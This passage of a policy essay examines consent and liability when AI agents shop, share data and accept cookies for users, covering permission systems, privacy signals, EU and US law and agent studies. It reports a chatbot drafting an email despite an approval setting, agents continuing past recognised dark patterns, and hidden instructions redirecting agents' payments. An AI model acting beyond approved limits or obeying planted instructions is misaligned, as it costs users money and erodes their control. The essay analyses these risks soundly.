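Li, Khabra and colleagues (2026), in *Options, Not Clicks*, built ConLeash, a system that offers permissions between these extremes. It describes each action by where the data comes from and goes, how sensitive the data is, and what the action would change. If an earlier permission covers all of these, the action goes ahead. Otherwise, the user chooses from several permissions of different scope, such as letting the agent search one file or the whole project folder. Users can also write rules that no later permission can override, such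 as "never send the tax form to others".

Sixteen people did six tasks each, three with ConLeash and three with an ordinary permission dialog. They chose a lasting permission in 46.3% of decisions with ConLeash and 13.3% with the ordinary dialog. With ConLeash, 41.9% of the agent's actions went ahead without a prompt because earlier permissions covered them. Fifteen participants preferred ConLeash, and one had no preference.

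People seem more willing to give a lasting permission when they can narrow it. The study doesn't show whether the scopes they chose matched what they wanted, because someone can pick "whole project folder" as carelessly as "always allow". The sample was only 16 people, nine of whom used AI agents every day. Before the experiment, 13 said they used "always allow" just to get rid of prompts, yet participants rarely chose it during the study. They may have been more careful than usual because researchers were watching.

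Li and colleagues also replayed 50 real sessions from six developers. They counted 291 actions that went beyond what the user had previously allowed. ConLeash caught 278 of them, Claude Code's auto mode caught six, and "always allow" caught none. Auto mode, however, checks for dangerous actions, not actions outside an earlier permission. The researchers counted the 291 using ConLeash's own definition of a boundary, so the comparison favours their system.

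ConLeash correctly enforced 45 of the 48 rules that participants wrote in ordinary language. The other three, such as "don't touch my photos", were too vague. The system can't express a time limit such as "allow for today", which is one of the basic limits of a standing authorisation. An AI model classifies each action and ordinary code then makes the decision, so a misclassified action can get past a limit even when the code works correctly.

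*How Agents Ask for Permission* (Michael and Roesner, 2026) found similar gaps in a broader survey of 21 systems, most of them research proposals, that let individual users set permissions for agents. Twelve tried to reduce the effort for users, eleven used a formally precise language for the rules, and twelve enforced the rules predictably, without leaving the decision to an AI model. No system fully achieved all three. Only six clearly let users change or revoke a permission later, and two of those allowed changes only between sessions.

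Michael and Roesner also tried five commercial agents from Anthropic and OpenAI in May and June 2026. These were better than the research systems at letting users change their settings, but users mostly had to choose between frequent prompts and an AI reviewer they could barely control. ChatGPT's ordinary chat mode asked about every action that needed permission and offered no way to approve any in advance. Its agent mode, which operated a remote browser, had no permission settings for that browser. The Claude chatbot created an email draft without asking, even with the setting "needs approval". Claude Cowork, a desktop agent, gave users no way within the app to revoke access to a folder in an existing session.

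The researchers tested the products from the outside, and these products change quickly. OpenAI's dots, which appeared that September, already let users write rules about which actions need approval. But a clear rule isn't enough if the product applies it loosely, as the Claude example suggests, or if the user can't take it back.

### Too wide, too old, too many

People have good reason to set limits too wide, because a tight limit interrupts them today and a loose one does harm only if the agent later goes wrong. Menus of preset limits can have the same effect, since someone who expects to spend $60 and can choose between $50 and $100 will probably choose $100. An agent may then treat the limit as a budget, and a seller who learned of it could raise the price to match. AP2 reduces the risk of such price increases by sending the spending limit to the wallet and the payment firms in one mandate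 and the product list to the merchant in the other.

ConLeash starts with narrow limits and widens them on request. This is a sensible but incomplete answer, because each request arrives in the middle of a task, when the user most wants to continue.

Limits also become outdated. A $50 cap that is generous this year may rule out every decent plan in three years, or the user may lose their job and want to spend half as much. AP2's specification recommends the shortest expiry that lets the agent finish its task. This works for buying a pair of trainers, but an agent that manages household bills needs authority for months, and renewing it every hour would bring back the prompts that standing authorisation was meant to replace. It would make more sense for the agent to ask again when something relevant changes, such as the price or the type of contract, and for the user to review the limits occasionally.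 Users can revoke authority for purchases quickly, because the agent needs a new payment token for each one and the wallet can refuse to issue it.

The third problem is that small permitted payments add up, just as individually approved ones do. A limit of $50 a day at each of five shops permits $7,500 in a 30-day month. In its system for agents, the payments company Dakota requires a customer who adds a payee to have an overall ceiling on the amount or number of payments, because each payee otherwise has a separate budget.

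Under AP2, an open mandate normally covers a single purchase, and the agent mustn't present it again unless the first attempt fails. If the user allows repeated use, a budget can cap total spending, but a firm has to keep a running total and refuse any payment that would exceed the budget. Not every implementation does this; FARIGATE, a gateway for checking agents' payments, lists merchants, payees, amounts and dates among the limits it checks, but not budgets. If a user had two wallets, each would have its own running total, and neither would show the user's combined spending.

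Personal data is harder to cap than spending, because sharing it doesn't reduce a balance. The user could let the agent give their address to at most three broadband providers, but would have to set that limit outside AP2, whose limits cover purchases and payments.

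## Letting software decide whether to consent

A spending limit doesn't determine how an agent should answer a cookie banner or whether it should give a broadband provider the user's address. Software can transmit a choice the user has already made, as a browser does when it sends every site a signal that its user refuses tracking. It can also make the choice itself by estimating what the user would want, in which case the user has decided only to rely on the software.

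The same product can both pass on a user's decisions and make decisions for the user. A browser can pass on the instruction "Never let advertisers track me" unchanged, but to follow "Share my details only with firms I'd trust", it has to judge which firms the user would trust.

### Signals that websites got round

A preference signal is a machine-readable message that a browser or device sends to every site, stating a person's privacy choices. An early attempt, the Platform for Privacy Preferences (P3P), became a web standard in 2002. Each site published its privacy policy in code, and the visitor's browser compared the policy with the visitor's settings. Internet Explorer, then the dominant browser, blocked certain cookies from sites whose code was missing or unsatisfactory, but it couldn't check whether the code was accurate. In 2010 Pedro Leon, Lorrie Cranor and colleagues examined the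 short P3P policies of 33,139 sites and found errors in about a third. Thousands of sites had posted the same invalid policy, a known workaround for Internet Explorer's cookie blocking.

Do Not Track, proposed in 2009, was much simpler. With every page request, the browser sent a signal asking the site not to track the user. Sites were supposed to comply, though no law required them to. A standards group argued for more than seven years, partly over what counted as tracking, and closed in 2019 without a finished standard. In 2012, while the group was still working, Microsoft turned the signal on by default in a new version of Internet Explorer, which gave advertisers a reason to ignore it. Advertising groups argued that the signal no longer showed what any particular user wanted. The argument served their interests, but it had some merit, because a setting the user has never touched reflects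 the browser maker's choice.

### Global Privacy Control

Global Privacy Control (GPC) uses nearly the same technique as Do Not Track, but some laws require sites to obey it. When a user turns it on, the browser adds a line to each page request that tells the site not to sell or share the user's data. Twelve US states require businesses to honour the signal (Kollnig, 2026, *Digital Omnibus Proposal Could Finally End Europe’s Cookie Banner Problem*). In 2022 the cosmetics retailer Sephora paid $1.2 million to settle a case in which California's attorney general accused it of ignoring GPC, among other things. From January 2027 California will also require every browser to offer an opt-out signal. Zimmeck, the founder of GPC, counts at least 385,000 websites that have implemented it (*Can we solve the cookie banner problem in the EU?*).

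The signal can only refuse permission, and it restricts the sale and sharing of data, not what a site collects for its own use. Within that scope, it suits agents well. Ten of the 23 requests in the internet example were cookie banners, and an agent's browser could send the same refusal to all ten sites without interrupting the user. But the state laws protect their own residents, and a site that guesses residence from an internet address may get it wrong when a Californian's agent browses from a data centre in Virginia.

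### Europe's dispute over asking once

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed a binding signal for the EU that could convey consent as well as refusal. It would become Article 88b of the GDPR, as part of a package called the Digital Omnibus. According to Mondaq's *EU Proposes Sweeping Reforms To The GDPR*, websites and apps would have to let people consent through automated, machine-readable means, and browser makers would have to let users grant or refuse consent.

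The member states rejected the idea. A compromise text of 18 June 2026 dropped Article 88b, and the negotiating position the Council of the EU agreed on 21 October also omits it, as Lewis Silkin's *Digital Rulebook* (2026) explains. The Council would instead exempt more cookies from consent, such as those that measure audiences or keep a device secure. It would also make sites wait four months after a refusal before asking again (Rijo, *EU Council agrees 4-month cookie re-ask wait for Digital Omnibus talks*, 2026).

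The European Parliament could still restore the article. Its members discussed a first draft report in July (Tar, 2026, *EU lawmakers' first draft sets stage for changes to Digital Omnibus package*). By 10 November Parliament had not agreed its position, and talks with the Council can't begin until it does. EU leaders want to finish the whole simplification programme by the end of 2027.

Campaigners object to repeated consent requests. The privacy group noyb estimates that Europeans click on cookie banners several billion times a year, and blames manipulative design for much of the resulting consent. Rijo (2026) reports in *19 groups ask EU to re-insert the cookie banner fix* that in September, 19 groups, including consumer and digital rights organisations, asked the EU to put Article 88b back and called it the only simplification in the package that would benefit people. Farronato and colleagues'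 model supports them, since it found that one choice in the browser was worth far more than fairer banners.

In *Press Publishers Slam EU Digital Omnibus Council Deal* (2026), the European Publishers Council welcomes the removal of browser-level choices and warns that lost advertising revenue would mean more paywalls and less reporting. Google has also lobbied against the article, and a study produced on its behalf estimated that €40–50 billion was at stake, according to PPC Land. Zimmeck replies that targeted advertisements earn publishers only about 4% more than generic advertisements or those matched to the page. Kollnig adds that online advertising did not collapse in California.

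The evidence for these replies is limited. In 2019 Google disabled cookies for some visitors to 500 large publishers' sites and found that revenue from those visitors fell by 52% on average. Google has an interest in that result, and the experiment probably overstates the effect of a general rule, because advertisers could move their spending to visitors who still had cookies. But the gap between 4% and 52% shows that the effect of cookies on publishers' revenue is unsettled. California's experience is also limited evidence, because GPC covers less than Article 88b would and, so far, mainly privacy-focused browsers and extensions offer it.

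Both noyb and the media group Bertelsmann expect many more people to refuse tracking once refusing is easy. noyb says that only 3–10% of people want tracking, while banners obtain consent rates of up to 90%. Bertelsmann's *Digital Omnibus* warns that automated signals would reduce consent rates and therefore the money available for journalism. The two disagree about whether the press should depend on refusal being hard. Both may be overestimating the change, because more than 60% of choices on Farronato and colleagues' neutral banner were to accept everything.

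The Commission exempted media companies, which could keep asking their readers directly. Bertelsmann answers that the exemption may not cover the outside firms that sell and measure its advertisements. It also objects that browser makers, which often sell advertising too, would control the defaults and the wording of the question. The history of Do Not Track supports this worry. Yet Google, which makes the most popular browser, opposes the plan. Kollnig also recalls that the New York Times and the Washington Post backed GPC early because they expected it to make them less dependent on Google.

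Another objection is legal. AmCham Estonia's *ITL Position Paper EU Digital Omnibus* (2026) questions whether one central prompt that covers every website is compatible with the GDPR. General consent is hard to reconcile with the rule that consent be specific. noyb replies that people could still consent site by site and purpose by purpose, and one existing design, Advanced Data Protection Control, lets them do this. The objection does not apply to a general refusal, because the GDPR sets no conditions for refusing. A signal that could only refuse would remove most banners for people who want no tracking, while everyone else would still be asked.

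### Predicting what a user would allow

Ten more of the 23 requests in the internet example concern the user's address. A blanket refusal is no use here, because the user wants some firms to have it. Wu, Yang and colleagues, in *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents*, built an assistant that predicts how each user would answer such requests. (This team is separate from the Wu and colleagues who surveyed developers.)

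The researchers recruited 205 people in the United States and asked them to train an imaginary personal assistant. Participants answered 20 questions about sharing particular data with particular tools, such as a travel booking service. They could say yes or no, either permanently or only for that occasion. A language model predicted a person's answers from their earlier ones, their age, gender and education, and what they had said about AI and privacy. It also received suggestions based on people who had answered similarly. The researchers tested it on the permanent answers of 181 participants.

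| Earlier tasks the assistant had learned from | Correct predictions | Refusals it wrongly predicted as permission |
|---|---|---|
| None | 66.9% | 30.6% |
| 1–4 | 77.7% | 25.4% |
| 4–16 | 85.1% | 15.2% |

A few answers from the user helped a lot. For new users, the assistant was right less often than a program that shared everything would have been, since 69% of the answers in the test were permissions. But such a program would also have shared everything that people wanted to withhold, so the right-hand column matters more for consent. Even with the longest history, the assistant would have shared data in about one in seven cases where the user refused.

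The assistant can also be set to answer only when it is confident. At a strict setting, it answered 25.9% of requests and got 94.4% of those right. If a user's agents made 400 such requests a day, it would answer about 104, get about six of those wrong, and leave about 296 for the user.

The assistant was least accurate for people whose answers depended on the subject. One participant was generally willing to share data for travel and fitness but not for finance or shopping. That is a sensible position, but the assistant predicted this person's answers correctly only 49% of the time. Participants also disagreed most about sensitive items, such as account credentials, and least about items such as music history. Prediction is therefore likely to work better for less sensitive data, where mistakes matter less.

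An assistant that copies people's answers will also copy their mistakes. When participants wrongly believed that a task needed a piece of data, they shared it 78% of the time. Yan's participants approved 40% of an agent's unnecessary actions, and an assistant that learned from their answers would have learned to do the same.

In *The Privacy Guardian Agent*, Freiberger (2026) proposes software that answers consent banners, but does not test it. A short questionnaire would sort users by how much they know and care about privacy. The agent might accept analytics cookies on news sites for an unconcerned user, but would reject all tracking by outside firms for a strict one. It would read each site's privacy policy, and if the policy was ambiguous or the risk high, it would explain what was uncertain and ask the user. It could also suggest a different site when even the minimum terms looked dangerous.

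Referring hard cases to the user is the right idea, and it fits the finding that people heed warnings that are rare and usually justified. But it can still leave the user with most of the decisions. Wu and colleagues' assistant had to leave three-quarters of requests unanswered to reach 94.4% accuracy. The user's profile is itself a risk because it reveals their values and habits. Freiberger would keep it on the user's own device.

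### Whether a correct guess is consent

Even if a software assistant always predicted correctly what its user would agree to, its prediction would not be the user's consent. If a man would happily lend his neighbour a ladder, but the neighbour takes it while he is out, the man may not mind, but he has not given permission. The philosopher Ronald Dworkin made the same point in 1973 about political theories that rest on what people would have agreed to. He wrote that a hypothetical contract is "no contract at all".

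When patients can't speak for themselves, doctors act on relatives' predictions of what the patient would have chosen. A 2006 review by David Shalowitz and colleagues found that relatives and other representatives predicted correctly 68% of the time, about as often as Wu and colleagues' assistant did with a new user. Annette Rid and David Wendler proposed in 2014 that software could predict such patients' wishes from data about similar people. In 2024, Brian Earp and colleagues suggested training a language model on the patient's own writing. These proposals are for people who have lost the ability to decide, whereas an agent's user still has that ability but can't make 400 decisions a day.

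The user can, however, agree to rely on the predictions. The consent then comes from that decision, which has to pass the same test as any standing authorisation. More accurate predictions make delegating wiser, but they aren't consent without that decision. A user can reasonably accept the risk if they know that the assistant will share their address with firms like those they have approved before, and that it gets about one refusal in seven wrong. Tapping "turn on smart permissions" just to dismiss a dialog doesn't count as accepting that risk.

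Predictions are also harder to authorise than rules. A user can work out beforehand what the rule "never share my tax return" will do. An assistant that learns from each of the user's answers may share more next month than it does now, although the user never decided to widen its authority.

The GDPR is even stricter, because consent has to come from the person's own statement or action. One of its recitals lists choosing technical settings as a way to consent, so people can apparently decide in advance and let software deliver the answer. But they have to know at least who will use their data and for what purpose. A browser that transmits "yes to audience measurement by this newspaper" could meet that condition. An assistant probably can't meet it by assuming the user wouldn't mind and accepting a banner from a firm they have never heard of.

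Freiberger leaves the legal question open and describes the Guardian as a "decision-support tool rather than a legal proxy". That description is fair when the user makes the final decision, but not when the agent accepts cookies by itself. In the EU, an assistant would carry less legal risk if it refused automatically and asked the user only when they might want to agree. A provider that needs the customer's address to prepare a quote can usually rely on the customer's request instead of consent, though it would need another justification for passing the address on.

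### Agents that fall for dark patterns

Software that decides whether to consent has to cope with dark patterns, which are page designs that steer users toward the outcome the designer wants. In *Investigating the Impact of Dark Patterns on LLM-Based Web Agents* (2025), Ersoy and colleagues put web agents on test sites that each contained one dark pattern, and the agents fell for it 41% of the time on average. *DECEPTICON* (2025), by Cuvin and colleagues, used 700 tasks, 100 of them from real websites. Dark patterns steered agents to the intended outcome in more than 70% of tasks, compared with 31% for people.

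Larger models, and models that reasoned for longer, did worse in the *DECEPTICON* tests. This may be because more capable agents are better at completing whatever steps a page sets out, including those that don't serve the user. Warnings in the agent's instructions and separate models that checked for manipulation did not reliably help. In another 2025 study, Tang and colleagues found that agents sometimes recognised a dark pattern and carried on anyway, because they put finishing the task first. Human supervision helped, but it took up the supervisors' attention.

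Newer models have replaced all those tested in these experiments, and developers can train agents to resist known tricks, so the percentages may be too high for the agents of late 2026. The tasks also contained more traps than ordinary online shopping. Still, the results weaken the case for expecting software to protect users simply because it reads everything. An agent can read 8,000 words about advertising partners and still fail to untick a box for router insurance because the page presents the insurance as part of the order.

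A design that misleads one copy of a model will probably mislead most copies, and so affect a large share of the model's users, whereas a misleading button shown to people catches only some of them. Sellers therefore have good reason to look for designs that mislead agents. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine expects sellers to tailor their content to influence agents, and thinks it may be hard to distinguish persuasion from interference.

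### Worse deals that nobody noticed

Software agents can also choose poorly among offers. In November 2025 Microsoft researchers published *Magentic Marketplace*, a simulated market in which AI agents for customers dealt with AI agents for businesses, such as restaurants. With good search results, the best models came close to the best available outcome for their customers. But the models strongly favoured the first offer, which gave speed of reply a 10- to 30-fold advantage over quality. More search results tended to make outcomes worse, because most agents still contacted only a few businesses.

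The researchers also had some businesses use fake credentials, invented reviews and hidden instructions. Some models resisted nearly all of these attacks, but with the weakest models, attackers could redirect every payment to themselves. The customers and restaurants were simulated, so the experiment shows how models behave but not what anyone would lose. If the agent choosing the internet contract preferred first offers, a user who asked for the cheapest of ten providers might get the one that responded first.

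In *Project Deal* (2026), Anthropic had AI agents bargain over real goods on behalf of real people. It gave 69 of its employees $100 each, and its AI model Claude interviewed them about what they wanted to buy and sell. Agents then negotiated in an internal marketplace without checking back with them, and closed 186 deals worth just over $4,000 in total. Anthropic also ran versions of the market in which some people had a stronger model, Opus 4.5, and others a weaker one, Haiku 4.5.

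Sellers represented by the stronger model received about $2.70 more per item on average than those with the weaker model, and buyers paid about $2.45 less, in a market where a typical item sold for around $20. The people with the weaker model didn't seem to notice. They rated the fairness of their deals almost exactly as highly as the others did, at about 4 on a seven-point scale.

They could hardly have noticed, because nobody showed them the price the other model would have got. The sums were also small, and employees testing their own company's product may be unusually forgiving. But a household choosing broadband has the same problem, since it sees only one contract, not the ones a better agent would have found. Users can't judge from their own satisfaction whether their agent bargains well or even in their interest, and satisfaction was already a poor guide to protection in Yan's experiment.

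### A faithful servant

In *Agentic AI and consumers*, the UK's Competition and Markets Authority lists the risk that an agent is not a "faithful servant" among its main concerns. An agent might steer people towards products that earn its provider more, and the more it knows about someone, the harder the steering is to notice. The authority gives the example of a service that manages subscriptions and switches customers' broadband providers. The risks include hidden incentives and switches that don't match what the customer wanted. The authority thinks steering that harms consumers' economic interests is probably already unlawful.

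One bad choice doesn't show that an agent is disloyal. If it picks the $45 contract that rises to $61 over a better one, it may have misread the page, or its provider may earn a commission. Only choices made for many users can show which is happening, because honest mistakes should favour various firms, whereas commissions should skew choices towards the firm that pays them. A regulator or an independent tester could look for that pattern, unlike a single user.

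The authority suggests that agents disclose their incentives and affiliations. This helps users compare agents, but it also gives them another notice to read, and a provider could treat continued use as consent to the conflict of interest. A duty of loyalty instead requires the provider to act in the user's interest, whatever the user clicked. People accept that clients sign what their lawyer puts in front of them partly because the lawyer owes them such a duty. Broad instructions like "handle my bills" would be easier to justify if the agent's provider owed the user a similar duty.

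The AI AGENT Act, which Senator Mark Warner introduced in the US Senate in July 2026, would let users appoint registered agents to act for them on large platforms. The platforms could not simply shut those agents out, as Amazon has done with Muse. In return, according to Davis Wright Tremaine, agents and in effect their providers would have to avoid self-dealing, follow the user's instructions and expectations, act with the care of an ordinarily prudent person and keep records that others can audit. They could not use the user's data for advertising or profiling. The Federal Trade Commission could deregister a provider that broke the rules. The duties could not be waived, so a provider could not escape them through its terms of service.

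Lina Khan and David Pozen criticized similar proposals for social media companies in 2019, arguing that a firm can't be loyal to its users while its directors owe loyalty to shareholders who profit from exploiting them. The bill partly answers this by prohibiting the most obvious conflict, advertising based on users' data. Davis Wright Tremaine expects that this would push providers towards subscriptions and flat fees. But a loyal agent isn't necessarily competent, and the employees with the weaker model in Anthropic's market got worse prices even though their agents were loyal to them. It is unclear how much skill the bill's standard of ordinary prudence would require.

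The bill is still before a Senate committee. It doesn't settle when an agent can legally bind its user, or who pays when a properly registered agent acts without authority. A user whose loyal agent misread the renewal clause would still owe the provider $61 a month, unless some other rule released them from the contract.

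## Protection that does not depend on prior consent

EU shoppers who buy shoes online can return a pair that pinches, even if they didn't read the page carefully before ordering. Rules like this protect people whether or not their agreement was meaningful, so they are attractive when a program did the agreeing. In *Agentic AI and Consumer Protection*, a paper for the Brussels think tank CERRE, Busch (2026) notes that EU consumer law assumes a human buyer, and suggests paying less attention to the "magical moment" when a contract is concluded. The law can also undo a bad deal afterwards, shift the loss to someone else, or refuse to enforce a harmful term.

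### Undoing the deal

Under EU law, consumers can withdraw from most online contracts within 14 days without giving a reason. The period runs from delivery for goods and from the day of the contract for services. It lasts up to a year longer if the seller never told the consumer about the right. The right is well suited to agents' mistakes, because the consumer doesn't have to show that there was a mistake or who made it.

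Lewis Silkin's *EU Consumer Law Gets A Trim* (2026) explains that a consumer who cancels a service has to pay for the part already received. Leaving a €45 broadband plan after ten days would therefore cost about €15. The right to cancel doesn't cover fresh food, so it would not have applied to Fowler's eggs. It also excludes made-to-order goods and hotel rooms for fixed dates.

Since June 2026, EU sellers have also had to provide a withdrawal button wherever people order online. The button doesn't appear when an agent buys through a direct connection between programs, so Busch raises the idea of a "withdrawal API", a standard message with the same effect. The user's agent could then cancel any purchase the user rejected.

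A user in the middle of a task gives a confirmation prompt only a few seconds, whereas a withdrawal period lets them read a one-page report on the contract over the weekend. But the withdrawal period helps only with problems found before it ends. A renewal clause that nobody noticed in January causes harm a year later, and according to Freshfields, the duty to provide a withdrawal button doesn't cover cancellations at that stage.

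Americans who buy online have no comparable general right. The federal cooling-off rule covers sales at people's homes and similar places, so returns to online shops depend mostly on the shop's own policy. Section 10 of UETA gives buyers a narrower right. In the version on the West Virginia Legislature's *Effect of change or error* page, it applies to an error "made by the individual in dealing with the electronic agent of another person". Someone who types 11 instead of 1 on an automated order page can cancel if the page gave them no chance to prevent or correct the mistake. They must also tell the shop promptly, return the goods and not have benefited from them.

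It is doubtful whether section 10 covers a mistake by the user's own agent. The Future of Privacy Forum reads it as letting people escape an agent's transaction if they had no opportunity to correct it. The statute's wording is narrower. It seems not to cover an agent that mistakenly orders eleven pairs of shoes, because the user did not make the error and was not dealing with the shop's program. The Act's official commentary supports the narrow reading. It treats an electronic agent's mistake as a system error and leaves it to other rules, mainly the law of mistake, which was argued unsuccessfully in *Quoine*.

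A user who mistypes an instruction to the agent has a slightly better argument, because they made the error themselves and the company that runs the agent is arguably the "other person". But undoing the instruction wouldn't automatically cancel the order the shop received.

A shop can also avoid section 10 by including a "check your order" page, however fast the agent passes through it. Maryland's law on software and digital information is worded more generously. According to the text reproduced in Pocket Law's *Electronic error*, consumers can escape a message they did not intend if it contained an error they made "using an information processing system" that offered no reasonable way to correct it. An AI agent could count as such a system.

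Customers can also get money back by disputing a payment. US credit-card users generally have 60 days after a statement to dispute a charge for goods that they did not accept or that did not arrive as agreed. EU customers have eight weeks to get most direct debits refunded without giving a reason. Neither remedy cancels the contract, so a broadband provider can still bill the customer for a refunded payment.

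### Payments by the user's own software

If a thief uses a stolen card, the bank usually bears most of the loss. In the US, Regulation E protects debit cards and bank accounts. It defines an unauthorised transfer as one that someone other than the consumer initiates without actual authority, and from which the consumer gets no benefit. A consumer who reports a stolen card within two business days of discovering the theft loses at most $50. The maximum rises to $500 if the consumer takes longer. If a theft appears on a statement and the consumer does not report it within 60 days, there is no limit on losses after that.

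The definition has an exception for anyone to whom the consumer gave the card or login. Their transfers count as authorised, even if they exceed what the consumer intended, until the consumer tells the bank to stop accepting them. If a parent lends a teenager a debit card for petrol and the teenager buys a games console, the parent has no claim against the bank. Goodwin's *Authorizing Agentic Payments* (2026) applies this rule to AI agents, and the US Consumer Bankers Association (CBA) warns that consumers may have to pay for their agents' mistakes.

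The rule doesn't fit software exactly because its exception refers to a "person". Chargeflow (2026), a company that handles payment disputes, found no guidance from the regulator on whether an AI agent counts as one. But if the agent is just a tool, the consumer arguably initiated the payment, so it still isn't unauthorised. Credit cards fall under Regulation Z, which treats a payment as authorised if whoever made it had actual, implied or apparent authority, and an agent with a correct login and a working card appears to have authority.

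Banks are uneasy too. Dickinson Bradshaw's *New Reg E Liability* (2026) warns that they may have to cover agents' errors, because Regulation E also makes them responsible for "incorrect" transfers. That word more naturally describes a payment of the wrong amount than a correct payment for the wrong plan. When a congressman asked about such cases in June 2026, a lobbyist for large banks said the questions "are just beginning to be investigated and considered", according to *AI agents raise new questions around liability and consumer protection* (Office of Rep. Bill Foster, 2026).

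Under EU payment law, a payment requires the customer's consent, given in the way they agreed with the bank. Without it, the bank must normally refund the payment by the end of the next business day, provided the customer reports it without undue delay and within 13 months. The customer may have to bear up to €50 if the payment instrument was lost or stolen, and the whole loss if they were grossly negligent. A bank might treat giving a passcode to a software agent as gross negligence.

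A payment within limits that the bank accepted is authorised, even if the purchase is foolish. If the agent pays €61 under a signed limit of €50, the user has a good argument that the payment was unauthorised. Signed limits therefore restrain the agent and can also determine when the bank becomes liable.

Payments by hijacked agents are harder to classify. The CFPB's *Electronic Fund Transfers FAQs*, guidance from the US consumer finance regulator, treat a transfer as unauthorised, and so protect the victim, when a thief makes it with a login the victim was tricked into revealing. Victims who are tricked into sending the money themselves generally don't get this protection. If hidden text on a web page makes an agent pay a thief, the thief chose the payment but the user's own tool sent it. The user did nothing careless, which is a reason to treat the payment like one made with a stolen login,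 but no rule yet requires this.

These laws were written to deal with theft, so they don't cover an agent that chooses the wrong broadband plan. The user has to seek a remedy from the company that made or ran the agent.

### What a reasonable agent would have done

Many laws make liability depend on what someone knew or intended. In *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions*, Ayres and Balkin (2024) warn that companies could escape such laws by using software that has no intentions. They propose objective standards, under which a court would either presume that a program intended the foreseeable results of its actions, or compare the conduct of the people who built and used it with what reasonable people would have done.

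The usual reason to ask about someone's state of mind is to protect their freedom. A newspaper, for example, might print less if it had to pay damages for every honest error about a politician. Ayres and Balkin argue that this reason does not apply to a program, which has no liberty to protect and cannot be frightened into silence.

Under Ayres and Balkin's approach, people can't get out of a contract by saying they didn't know what their AI agent was doing, but whoever designs, trains or hosts the agent must take reasonable care to reduce its risks. For defective designs, they borrow a test from product liability, which weighs a product's risks against its usefulness and the cost of a safer alternative. An agent that knows the user's limit is $50 and signs a contract whose price later exceeds it would do badly on this test, since a safer design only has to read the price table to the end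 and ask one question.

The user wouldn't have to prove what the model "thought", or find a programmer who wrote the faulty rule, as the majority's method in *Quoine* required. Some scholars doubt that the law needs objective standards to reach this result. Jones Walker describes an argument by Gervais and Nay that courts have always inferred intent from conduct and attributed it to companies, which have no minds either. The two approaches would give the broadband customer much the same result, because both start from what the agent did.

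The law can also require users to take care. Ayres and Balkin, writing about defamation, expect people to verify an error-prone model's output before they publish it. A shopping agent's provider could likewise argue that its customers should have checked the contract. If a court accepted this, customers would again have to review each transaction to qualify for compensation. People review long runs of requests poorly, so a reasonable standard should treat their inattention as foreseeable.

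The type of loss is another obstacle to compensation. EU product-liability rules that apply from 9 December 2026 treat software as a product, but they cover injury, damaged property and lost data, not an overpriced contract. US negligence law often excludes purely financial losses too. The sums are also rarely worth a lawsuit. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *The Stick, the Carrot, and the Net* (2025) distinguishes between deterrence through blame, market-driven governance and quick relief for victims. A consumer who has lost a few hundred dollars needs quick relief, perhaps through an ombudsman or a fund that providers pay into.

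Regulators can act without waiting for anyone to sue. *Complying with consumer law when using AI agents* (2026), guidance from the UK's Competition and Markets Authority, makes a business as responsible for its AI agent as for an employee, even if another company built the agent. One of its examples is a comparison service whose agent keeps recommending deals that don't match what customers asked for. The business must fix the problem quickly or risk a fine of up to 10% of its worldwide turnover, and possibly an order to compensate customers.

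### Terms that nobody can agree to

Since 1993, EU law has released consumers from unfair standard terms, whether or not the consumer or an agent read them. A term is unfair if, contrary to good faith, it creates a significant imbalance in the parties' rights to the consumer's disadvantage. The rest of the contract remains binding where possible. The law's list of terms that may be unfair includes automatic renewal with an unreasonably early deadline for objecting.

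Courts generally can't apply this test to the price if the contract states it plainly. A clearly printed rise to €61 would probably be enforceable, while a clause requiring notice six months before renewal might not be. Bargaining agents could also weaken the protection, because it covers only terms that the parties did not negotiate individually. If the user's agent negotiates the length of the contract, the provider can argue that this term was individually negotiated. It would be perverse for users to lose protection because their software negotiated a clause they never saw. US courts can refuse to enforce an unconscionable term, but most look for both an unfair bargaining process and a harsh result.

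Solove would impose similar limits on the use of personal data. Firms that rely on weak consent would owe four duties: to obtain consent appropriately, to respect people's reasonable expectations, to be loyal to them, and not to expose them to unreasonable risk. A provider that received an address to prepare a quote could not sell it to advertisers, even if the agent had agreed to the sale.

Busch wants to build such protections into the protocols that agents and shops use to deal with each other, and calls this "compliance by protocol". A protocol could block an order unless it contained the required information and a route for disputes. It could also include a circuit-breaker that requires fresh approval above a certain price. This would fill the gaps that AP2 leaves on renewals and disputes.

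A protocol can check that the renewal field is filled in far more easily than it can check that the renewal is fair. Companies that build agents and run shops are drafting these standards, so they would be the ones turning consumer law into code. Busch would wait for the leading standards to emerge before translating detailed design rules into code, but wants lawmakers to settle the basic questions now.

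### The Digital Fairness Act

The European Commission proposed the Digital Fairness Act on 11 November 2026, but consumers can't rely on it yet. A week after the proposal, Parliament's tracker still listed it in the preparatory phase, according to Libnanews' *Entrapped subscriptions* (2026). Parliament and the member states still have to agree on a text, and there is no timetable so far. The rules would apply only 12 months after the act enters into force.

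For contracts of at least six months, sellers would have to send a reminder between one month and 14 days before an automatic renewal. A free trial would become a paid contract only after a reminder and the consumer's express agreement. Legal 500's *Dark Patterns, Free Trials And Cancel Buttons* (2026) adds that ending a contract online would have to be at least as easy as signing up. Some countries already have similar rules, such as Germany, which requires a cancellation button that works without an account, according to Inside Privacy's *Digital Fairness Act Series*.

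Article 26 would give standing authorisation a legal form. When consumers first use an agent, they would choose whether to confirm every contract, only those that meet criteria such as a maximum price, or none, and they could change this choice at any time. But if the agent's provider is paid for proposing a contract, or has another conflict of interest, the agent would have to disclose this and ask for confirmation, even if the user has chosen full autonomy. CIOtrends' *Evropská komise předložila návrh Digital Fairness Act* reports Busch's view that disclosure should stop agents becoming "double agents".

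People may tap through that prompt without reading it, as they do with others. The rule could still work, because an agent that earns commissions would have to keep interrupting its users, while one funded by subscriptions could finish the task without interrupting them. William Fry's *Digital Fairness Act Targets AI Agents* (2026) calls this "making autonomy the privilege of the unconflicted". Providers would have a reason to give up commissions even if nobody read the disclosures.

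The proposal doesn't decide who bears the loss when an agent makes an honest mistake, such as misreading an instruction. William Fry notes that it leaves the validity and effect of contracts to national law, so the answer would depend on which of 27 legal systems applies. The proposal's ban on dark patterns protects consumers from manipulative interfaces but doesn't mention hidden instructions aimed at their agents.

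DIGITALEUROPE (2026), a technology industry group, urged the Commission in March to pause and enforce existing law better, citing doubts about the evidence from the Commission's scrutiny board. The Commission estimates that its proposals could save consumers up to €13.7 billion a year (Cyprus Mail, *EU to ban misleading online sales tactics and subscription traps*, 2026). The industry's argument is stronger in markets that already have good rules, such as EU broadband.

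### Two more years at $61

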